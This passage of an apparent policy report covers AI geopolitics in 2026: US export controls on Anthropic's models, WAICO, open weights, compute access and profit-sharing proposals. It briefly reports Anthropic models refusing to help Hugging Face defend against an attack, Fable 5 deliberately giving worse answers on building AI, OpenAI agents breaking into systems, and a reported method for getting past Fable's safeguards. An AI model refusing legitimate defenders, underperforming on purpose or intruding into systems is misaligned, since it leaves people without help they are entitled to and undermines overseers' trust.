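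Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. When that failed, the government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls that barred all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Amazon's report was the immediate reason for the order, but it seems too weak to justify a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the same attack code. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

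A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Officials also considered Mythos more dangerous than any other model, so they may have worried less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about what else someone could get from Fable after bypassing its safeguards.

That worry had some basis. On 2 June, a week before it released Fable, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for the general release of such capabilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. But a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, so officials could have raised their doubts earlier.

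The two sides also had little trust in each other. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. This may have worsened the June dispute, but it isn't good evidence that the order was revenge. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

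Amazon's motive is unclear. It competes with Anthropic, but it had also invested in the company and stood to lose if Anthropic was harmed. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government early access to important new models and to provide staff to help test them. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

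### How excluded countries responded

European governments had complained even before the June order. Britain's AI Security Institute could test Mythos Preview, but the EU's AI Office could not. Cambridge researcher Harry Law suggested in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the British institute had a proven record while the EU office was still an "unknown quantity". According to The Decoder, POLITICO asked eight national cyber agencies, and only Germany's said it was talking to Anthropic about the model, though it hadn't been able to test it.

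The order turned complaints about one company into fear of the American government. Fortune (2026) reports that foreign politicians panicked over what some called a "kill switch". The EU depends on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. The European Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory". Amodei attended a lunch with leaders of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies.

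The Decoder reports that European researchers disagreed about what to do next. Some wanted a large joint investment in European AI. Others thought Europe couldn't catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Contracts would help if a supplier changed its mind, but much less if the US government ordered it to cut off access, because the supplier would have to obey.

Some European governments were already replacing American suppliers. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would drop Palantir for a French company, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. But data-processing software like Palantir's is much easier to replace than a frontier model.

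### Does restriction protect everyone?

The safety argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time to repair widely used software before many other developers have similar models. A model that can find thousands of flaws helps whoever uses it first, and people take longer to repair flaws than the model takes to find them. Anthropic expected many other developers to have such models within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards.

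This also protects people who never get access. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, Riley reports, and Mozilla has already fixed many of them for everyone who installs the update, wherever they live.

The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that withholding a closed model offers protection only until open models catch up. If the American developer that tested Zhipu's model in September was right, Mythos Preview led open models in building complete attacks for about five months.

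Restrictions on AI models can also leave honest defenders without help. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but the models refused. It used an open Chinese model instead, according to Forlini.

Critics also worry that restriction protects the companies already ahead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are partners in Project Glasswing and are helping Anthropic write a standard for judging how serious a safeguard failure is. They understand the problem well, but they would also benefit from rules that smaller competitors would find hard to meet. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns of this danger, although its publisher has a link to Amazon's board. It also notes that Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers about how to build powerful AI, which may slow dangerous research but also hinders anyone trying to compete with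 Anthropic.

Choosing partners by the number of people an attack could harm favours global software companies over small countries. An attack on the payment system of a country with five million people could not meet Anthropic's threshold of 100 million people at risk, however much that country depended on the system. The threshold wasn't a strict rule, and the partners' work protects many countries, but software that only one small country uses is likely to be protected last.

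The case for giving approved users a short head start is strong when a model is good at hacking. It weakens as the months pass and as developers withhold more functions, especially if they don't say whom they have approved or why. An outside body could choose the users instead, but it would need the technical skill to judge the risks and the independence to refuse a powerful applicant.

### What each government can make its companies do

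The American government can stop a release within hours, as it did with Fable. One person told Axios that this amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". Trump's June order on early government access is voluntary, but companies that saw what happened to Fable have good reason to agree. The government is also a large customer, and the Pentagon's label barred Pentagon staff and partners from using Anthropic's products.

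The US government has been less successful at making a company build what it wants. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's request in February and still prospered. It also refused informal requests to withdraw Fable and complied only when it received a formal order.

China's government has broader formal powers. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Beijing can also pressure developers through state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and its control over chip imports.

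Washington's approach now resembles China's in giving the government early access to models, but France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, which advises the French government on digital policy, goes too far in saying that the two closely mirror each other. The Chinese rules also cover political content, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese developer publicly refusing its country's armed forces and prospering afterwards.

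Even so, Beijing doesn't direct everything its companies do. The 2023 rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a model without passing that assessment.

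## What can other countries obtain, and on what terms?

Countries without a frontier developer can buy American chips and services or download Chinese models for free. The United States can supply much more computing power, but its offer mostly suits countries that can pay, and the US government can restrict access later. China shares its models more freely but has few advanced chips to export. Neither offer gives other countries a say over the next frontier model, and they spend far too little on their own projects to build one.

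### What Washington offers

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. He told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete AI packages for sale abroad. Each package must include chips, data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications for a field such as health care or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to and propose who will own and run the data centres. The government can support a sale with loans, loan guarantees and diplomacy, but the buyer still has to pay and export controls still apply.

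A complete package is convenient for a ministry with few engineers, but a single part may be hard to replace because the same group of companies supplies the whole package.

The largest deals so far are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Reuters reported that a draft agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The White House said that in return the Emirates would finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. The first large licences covered far fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain.

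Countries may have to offer Washington more than money to obtain chips. MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* links the July 2026 easing of chip limits for the Emirates to the country's support in the conflict with Iran. Few countries can offer as much money, energy and military value as the Emirates.

Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025, is also open to less wealthy partners. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel, Australia and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration. The European Commission has since joined for the whole EU, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which describes the official aim as securing the supply chains that AI needs. The declaration is not binding and gives members no right to buy chips. Less than a year after Singapore signed,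 the Commerce Department added it and four other countries to the many destinations for which exporters of advanced chips generally need a licence.

### What Beijing offers

China's most valuable offer is its open-weight models, which a hospital or ministry can download without any agreement between governments. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) calls AI an "international public good".

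At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries access to an AI tool that warns of dangerous weather, Fortune (2026) reports. He also promised more cooperation with regional groups in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and the Arab world.

The training offer is small, at 1,000 places a year for well over a hundred developing countries, or fewer than ten each. How much it helps depends on whether a place means a doctorate or two weeks of lectures. The weather tool could save lives quickly, but the countries that use it will probably depend on China to maintain it.

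Beijing has less to offer in computing. Huawei sells cloud services and data-centre equipment in many countries, but it can't make enough AI chips even for China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. Those 3,000 chips would have been less than a tenth of the number Washington later approved for G42 alone.

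### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 signatories (第一财经, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026).

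Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to match members that need something with members that can supply it, train people, align technical standards and national strategies, encourage open-source development, and cooperate with the UN and other organisations. None of the functions he lists obliges members to give each other chips, models or money.

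The matching service could still lead to such deals if someone is willing to supply the goods. At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing in November, an Iranian official called for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. His request suggests that membership does not already provide this access.

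A council of all the members makes decisions by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 signatories joined and only 26 came to a meeting, 18 votes would be enough. Magliveras mentions no veto or extra votes for China, so on paper the others could outvote it. But they could decide only the organisation's own programme. He mentions no power for the council to tell a Chinese company which model to build or whether to publish its weights.

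WAICO's members pay on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The scale has ten classes of contribution and a lower one for the least developed countries. The council can also accept money from companies and individuals, and WAICO can earn income from its projects. The postal union's regular budget is about $50 million a year. If WAICO collected the same amount and spent it all on chips, it could buy between 1,000 and 1,700, at $30,000 to $50,000 for each chip and its share of a server. China could contribute much more, but WAICO would then depend on China.

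The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Magliveras thinks this low number is risky, because an organisation with three members could take decisions with a single vote in favour. Under the two-thirds rule, that could happen only if the other member at the meeting abstained. China ratified first, in November. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says that Russia's acceptance and the agreement itself both took effect on 26 November, but it doesn't name a third country, so the agreement may not be in force yet.

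No G7 or EU country signed in July, but The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that WAICO can still shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. It would most plausibly do so through technical standards. If a health ministry builds its records system to a standard that Chinese software already meets, Chinese suppliers will have an advantage for years.

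Beijing has since invited the EU and the United States to join. China's ambassador in Washington said the two countries could compete and cooperate at the same time, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Signing with Beijing or Washington has so far made little visible difference to a country's supply of chips. Brazil and Indonesia signed Beijing's agreement and Singapore signed Washington's declaration, but the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement to all three in November.

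### What an open-weight model gives

A country that downloads a model still has to run it, and the largest models need a lot of memory. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, fills about 1,050 gigabytes at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, holds 1,128 gigabytes, so the model fits with only about 78 to spare.

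The server needs that spare memory to store working data for every conversation. In the design DeepSeek introduced with its V3 model, this data takes up about 70 kilobytes per token (a word or part of one). A user who asks about a 100,000-token document, roughly the length of a novel, therefore takes up 7 gigabytes. The server could handle at most 11 such users at once, and fewer in practice because other software needs memory too.

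The operator can shrink the model by storing each parameter in 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. The weights then fill 525 gigabytes, and the same server has room for up to 86 of these users. The server's chips would cost roughly $240,000 to $400,000, which a university or a small ministry might afford. But the best open models are growing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs two such servers even at 4 bits.

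Once the model is running, its owner can keep sensitive records inside the country, train the model further on a local language and remove behaviour it dislikes. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese original avoided for political reasons. Customers of a closed model can't make changes that deep without the developer's help.

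Even when a model's weights are public, its licence may exclude some users. Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025 but did not license them to companies based in the EU. European customers could still use products that others had built with the models.

### What it withholds

Most developers of leading open-weight models don't release their training data, so a government can't check everything a model learned from, or remove a bad source and retrain the model.

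A server with eight H200s running at 40% of their top speed would need about 58 years to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5. Training the finished model further on a local language takes a tiny fraction of that computation, so a country can adapt a model that it could never have built.

A download also doesn't include the next version. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier advances in a year by nearly twice the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6, so a downloaded copy keeps working but soon becomes outdated. Alibaba has already kept one of its strongest models, Qwen3-Max, closed, and other Chinese developers could do the same once they have enough paying customers. Beijing could also forbid developers to publish their models.

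### Should developers publish weights at all?

The main objection to open release is that criminals can download the model too, and the developer can't cut off their access or stop them from removing the safeguards. The countries that gain most from free models may also have the weakest defences against their misuse.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reply in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that only the added risk should count, meaning what an attacker could do with the model that he couldn't already do with a search engine or an older model. This is the right test for a single release, and many models pass it easily. It is less reassuring for a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, because each may add little risk while the total becomes large. It also offers no reassurance about the first open model that can do something really dangerous.

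Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing texts about biological threats before training small models. The models still knew little about the subject after further training on 300 million tokens of such texts. But they could use dangerous information supplied in the question, so a search tool could undo some of the protection. It would also be hard to make a model good at programming but ignorant of software flaws.

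The strength of the objection therefore depends on the danger. Defenders can repair many software flaws in the months before open models catch up with closed ones, and they benefit from open models themselves, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. A vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update, so a few months' delay gives far less protection against biological weapons. A sensible developer would test each model before release and hold back any that crossed a set threshold of danger. Most models in use today could probably still be open, but countries that rely on free downloads would lose access to frontier models just as they became most powerful.

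### National models and shared computers

Some countries train their own models. Switzerland's public universities released Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, training methods and documentation of its data, so that others could reproduce it. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, which is slightly more than Kimi K2.5's. But Apertus was only about as good as Meta's Llama 3.1 from the previous year, and far weaker than Kimi K2.5.

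Compute alone therefore doesn't explain why middle powers, countries with real resources but no frontier developer, are so far behind. Kimi K2.5 came out four months after the Swiss model and has a more efficient design that uses only a small part of the model for each token. Its developer also had more experience and may have learned from the outputs of stronger models. The Swiss team had less data to use because it respected website owners who had opted out of AI training. Much of what the team lacked was know-how, which a country can't get by importing chips.

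Other governments give universities and companies access to shared computers. The IndiaAI Mission, which India approved in 2024 with about $1.25 billion for five years, rents more than 38,000 chips to universities and start-ups for less than a dollar an hour each. Even if every chip were as good as an H100, they would make up only 0.2% of the world's compute in May 2026. But they helped the Indian company Sarvam build a model with 105 billion parameters, which fits on a single H200 at 8 bits per parameter. A clinic that needs answers in Tamil may find such a model more useful than a stronger one it can't afford to run.

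The EU has 19 publicly supported "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to supercomputers. In February 2025, the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One gigafactory would have enough chips to train a competitive model. Governments can agree more easily on the 19 smaller sites because more countries get one, but chips scattered across many sites are much less useful for training a frontier model.

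### Pooling among smaller countries

Pooling resources works best when countries share a need that large companies neglect. Singapore put about $52 million into a programme that produced SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. Its developers built one version on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, so they paid only to adapt it. Chile led a similar project, Latam-GPT, with partners across Latin America. It started from a Llama model and cost about $550,000. Current AI, a foundation that France and its partners launched in 2025 with $400 million, pays for resources such as public data sets that no country would fund alone.

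The four largest American spenders plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, or about $2 billion a day. The last column below shows how long they would take to spend each budget at that rate.

| Programme | Budget | Time for the four companies to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Latam-GPT | about $550,000 | 24 seconds |
| Singapore's language-model programme | about $52 million | 37 minutes |
| Current AI, first pledges | $400 million | 5 hours |
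| IndiaAI Mission, over five years | about $1.25 billion | 15 hours |
| Proposed UN capacity fund | $3 billion | a day and a half |
| Proposed EU gigafactory fund | about $23 billion | 12 days |

The comparison is a little unfair to the small programmes, because most of the companies' money goes to serving customers around the world, and adapting an open model costs much less than building one. But no plausible increase in the smaller budgets would produce a frontier model, and even a jointly owned frontier project would need several of the richest middle powers to contribute for years.

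### What the UN adds

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise evidence without recommending policies. The United States voted against appointing them. The panel's preliminary report, *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), aims to assess AI's benefits and risks without undue optimism or pessimism. The dialogue, which is open to all governments, held its first session in July 2026.

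Magliveras points out that neither the UN's panel nor its dialogue can produce binding rules, and he considers much of the UN's discussion meaningless. That is too harsh on the panel, since a government with no testing institute of its own needs someone other than the companies selling AI to tell it what the technology can do. The UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The dialogue gives every nation a seat, but the companies that decide what to build don't have to follow its advice.

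Guterres has also proposed the capacity fund in the table, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. Its $3 billion is a target for voluntary contributions. At the chip prices used earlier, the whole sum would buy 60,000 to 100,000 chips, with nothing left for electricity or staff. That would be a lot of computing for universities and clinics in poor countries, but less than 1% of the world's total.

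## Could the income from AI be shared without sharing control?

Income from AI is legally easy to separate from control over it. Anthropic did so when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, in shares with a full claim on profits but no vote on general matters. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. A foreign government could own shares like Amazon's without having any say over what Claude does.

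It is much harder to find someone who will give such income away and keep giving it.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who receives | What makes it binding | Does money cross borders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | a company with extreme profits | whoever the clause names | a contract signed in advance | it can |
| Tax on AI profits or use | companies and partly their customers | the government that collects it | law | rarely |
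| Public wealth fund | taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | usually one country's residents | law, which later politicians can change | rarely |
| Government shareholding | the treasury, or the company | the treasury | ownership of the shares | only if the company is foreign |
| Free or cheap access | the developer | users it chooses | usually nothing | no, but the service does |

### A promise made before the profits exist

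*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The rate rises in steps, as with income tax, but the steps are based on profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

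| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| above 10% | 50% | none | nothing |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. That is more than twice what rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024.

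A company might agree to this because the promise has a low expected cost as long as such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that cost at $649 million in present value for a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning them. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The low expected cost also makes the promise easier to defend in an American court, which would judge the decision by what managers could expect when they made it.

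The argument is weaker now that huge profits look less remote. At a 20% chance, the same calculation gives about $13 billion, and more if the profits come before 2060. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies would use loopholes or accounting tricks to avoid paying.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if its share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In return, the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the cap. A company has the most reason to renegotiate a promise like this when it begins to expect large payouts.

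### How much each person would get

If a tenth of $100 billion in profit were divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, each person would get about $1.20. If profits were $10 trillion, the same share would give each person about $120.

The windfall clause would raise nothing in the smaller case, because with world output at roughly $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit. On a profit of $10 trillion, it would owe about $1.77 trillion, or $216 for each person in the world, because most of the profit would fall in the 20% bracket.

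If the same $10 billion went just to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $12 a year. That is still only about four days' income for someone who lives on $3 a day.

### What companies have promised

In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholder approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, and the fund might pay money directly to "specific populations". KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the first 5% would be worth $75 billion. Giving away a twentieth of that each year would provide about 46 cents per person worldwide.

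The founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic puts the total, including employees' pledges, at about a fifth of its stock. Outsiders could do little to enforce the company's part of the pledge. Anthropic will own the fund outright, and when it announced the plan it had not explained who would run it. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the pledge but told Boston 25 News (*Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*) that he wanted to see evidence before getting too excited.

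Elon Musk replied that companies should give shares directly to the public, and promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in 2027. He has so far made this promise only in posts on X. Shares for about 73 million children would be worth nearly $11 billion at $148 each. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) suggests he could use Trump Accounts, a federal programme of investment accounts for children.

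Free access is the easiest form of sharing to extend across borders. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a subscription that normally cost 399 rupees a month. At that price the year was worth about $54, which is more than it cost OpenAI to provide and far more than a $1.20 payment. Anthropic has offered 10,000 scientists around the world free use of Claude for up to a year, but it chooses them for their research, not because they are poor. Such offers also help companies find future customers, and they don't help people who need money for food.

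### Public funds, with and without votes

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed an American public wealth fund (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*). The fund would cover every citizen, including people with no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI also suggested a levy on companies that save money by replacing workers with machines. But OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", which commits the company to nothing. The critic Eryk Salvaggio called the paper an advertisement in the form of policy, published under pressure from an upcoming stock-market listing (2026, *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*).

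Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more forceful plan in June. His bill would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock into a national fund. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Those payments would total about $350 billion a year, which would be only $43 each if divided among everyone in the world. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise that much.

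Sanders wants control as well as income. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. A poll in July found that most Americans favoured making AI companies hand over half their stock (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). But according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, the bill will probably struggle, and it would tie taxpayers to the success of companies that displace workers and burn fossil fuels.

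In June Trump also planned to discuss public stakes with AI companies, although no legal mechanism for them existed, according to Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026). His government's purchase of about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 came close to income without control, because the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Zuckerman objects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) that the United States would have to borrow to pay for a national fund, and would be investing the money in companies that may never become reliably profitable.

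### The oil funds of Alaska and Norway

Supporters of an AI fund often point to Alaska and Norway, which both invest oil money for the public. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, typically $1,000 to $2,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. Norway instead uses its fund to help pay for public services. Zuckerman puts the Norwegian fund at more than $390,000 per citizen. Norway's guideline is to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or roughly $11,700 per citizen.

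Alaskans see their dividend arrive in their bank accounts, but that has not protected it from cuts. The governor reduced it by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that lawmakers did not have to pay the full amount set by the formula in state law.

Both governments controlled the oil before they shared the money. Oil companies have to drill where the oil is, so Norway can tax their profits at 78% and still attract them. Most countries have no frontier AI company to tax, and the American government doesn't own the ones in its territory. The oil funds are therefore good precedents for investing and paying out AI income, but poor ones for obtaining it without controlling the AI.

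Norway earns money from AI without building it. Its sovereign wealth fund invests only abroad and owns small stakes in thousands of companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Any country could buy listed shares like these if it had the money, but the poorest countries don't.

### Taxes in countries without AI companies

A poor country could lose income to AI as well as miss out on the profits. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI may undo development strategies based on cheap labour. If a call centre in Manila loses its work to an American model, its staff stop earning wages and the profit goes to California.

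*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that when profits flow abroad, inequality among a country's residents may fall because fewer of them are rich owners, but the country as a whole is poorer.

A tax on profits raises little where companies book few profits. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore recommends taxes on the use of AI, which any country with users could collect. A 5% tax on $100 million of AI sales in a country would raise $5 million, even if the seller booked no profit there. But local customers would probably pay part of the tax through higher prices, and the countries that use AI least would collect least. The tax would also be hard to collect from people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

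A powerful government can stop other countries from taxing its companies. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. Canada responded by dropping the tax the day before the first payments were due. A smaller economy would find such pressure even harder to resist.

Rich countries could instead tax their own AI companies and send some of the money abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes may be better than their clause overall, but point out that most taxes don't share money internationally. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that even at home, getting the revenue to the right people would take a specific law. A profit tax alone may also not be enough. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), it leaves everyone better off only when combined with a tax on the workers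 who build AI, and the right mix changes as AI becomes more productive.

### How rivalry keeps the money at home

OpenAI's proposed fund, Sanders's bill and Musk's promise would pay only people in the United States. Voters rarely want their government to send money abroad, which is enough to explain this even without the rivalry. But a government that sees AI as a source of power has another reason to keep the income, which it can spend on its own data centres, research and weapons. The US government also collects AI money from its rival through a 25% fee on H200 sales to China. China has offered other countries models and training, but no share of its companies' profits.

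Companies in a close race also want to reinvest what they earn. Zinner reports that Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026 and roughly $900 billion in all, mostly for compute. A company that gave away cash would have less to spend on chips than a rival that kept its cash. Donating shares avoids that problem because it dilutes the existing owners without taking money out of the business. The recipients can wait for dividends or sell the shares.

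Competition may leave little profit to share. If several developers have equally good models, they will have to cut prices, and customers around the world will get much of the benefit even without a fund.

O'Keefe and colleagues hope that sharing profits across borders would make countries less hostile in their competition for AI. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives this some support, because its two equal countries become more willing to pause together as the winner's advantage shrinks. But sharing profits reduces only the economic part of that advantage. A government that fears its rival's army would still fear it after being paid, and would have to trust its rival to keep paying after winning.

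### Would the recipients be dependent?

Alaskans could not prevent cuts to their dividend, even though they elect the politicians who made the cuts. A Kenyan who received money from an American company would have even less protection, because they could not vote anyone out. Owning the shares outright is safer, but shares held abroad can still be frozen, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

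Amazon and Google are less exposed than other owners of non-voting shares, because they also supply Anthropic's compute. Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts can give them rights that their shares don't. A poor country with the same shares would have no such contracts.

Income from AI can also make people less willing to use whatever control they have. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but a family that relied on its AI dividend might vote against a safety rule that would reduce the payment.

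The best reply is that most people would notice money more than a say over AI. Few families could name a director of Anthropic, but a family of four would notice $4,000 a year from Sanders's fund. A payment of $1.20, however, would be too small to notice. Control also matters most when something goes wrong, such as an AI-assisted attack on a local hospital, and a dividend would do little to make up for that harm.

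A country could protect its income without asking for a say over the models. It could demand shares at the start instead of yearly payments, then sell some and invest the proceeds elsewhere, so it would lose less if one company failed or changed its mind. It could also rely on Delaware law, since many large American companies are registered there. That law lets holders of a class of shares vote on changes that would damage the class's rights. None of these measures would let the country delay the release of a model it considered dangerous.

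## What have Washington and Beijing agreed, and what would a larger agreement need?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions. None of this limits what either country may build. An agreement to set such limits would require each side to check that the other was complying, and many of the tools for doing so are still research projects.

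### Beijing in May

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced little written agreement on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Beijing also used. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, argues that the two sides meant different things by it, since Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine. A few days after the visit, China's foreign ministry said the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

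Accounts of the meeting also mentioned "standard guardrails". The Next Web reported that the governments had not publicly agreed what these would cover, and that the visit had produced no schedule, working group or signed text.

### Washington in September

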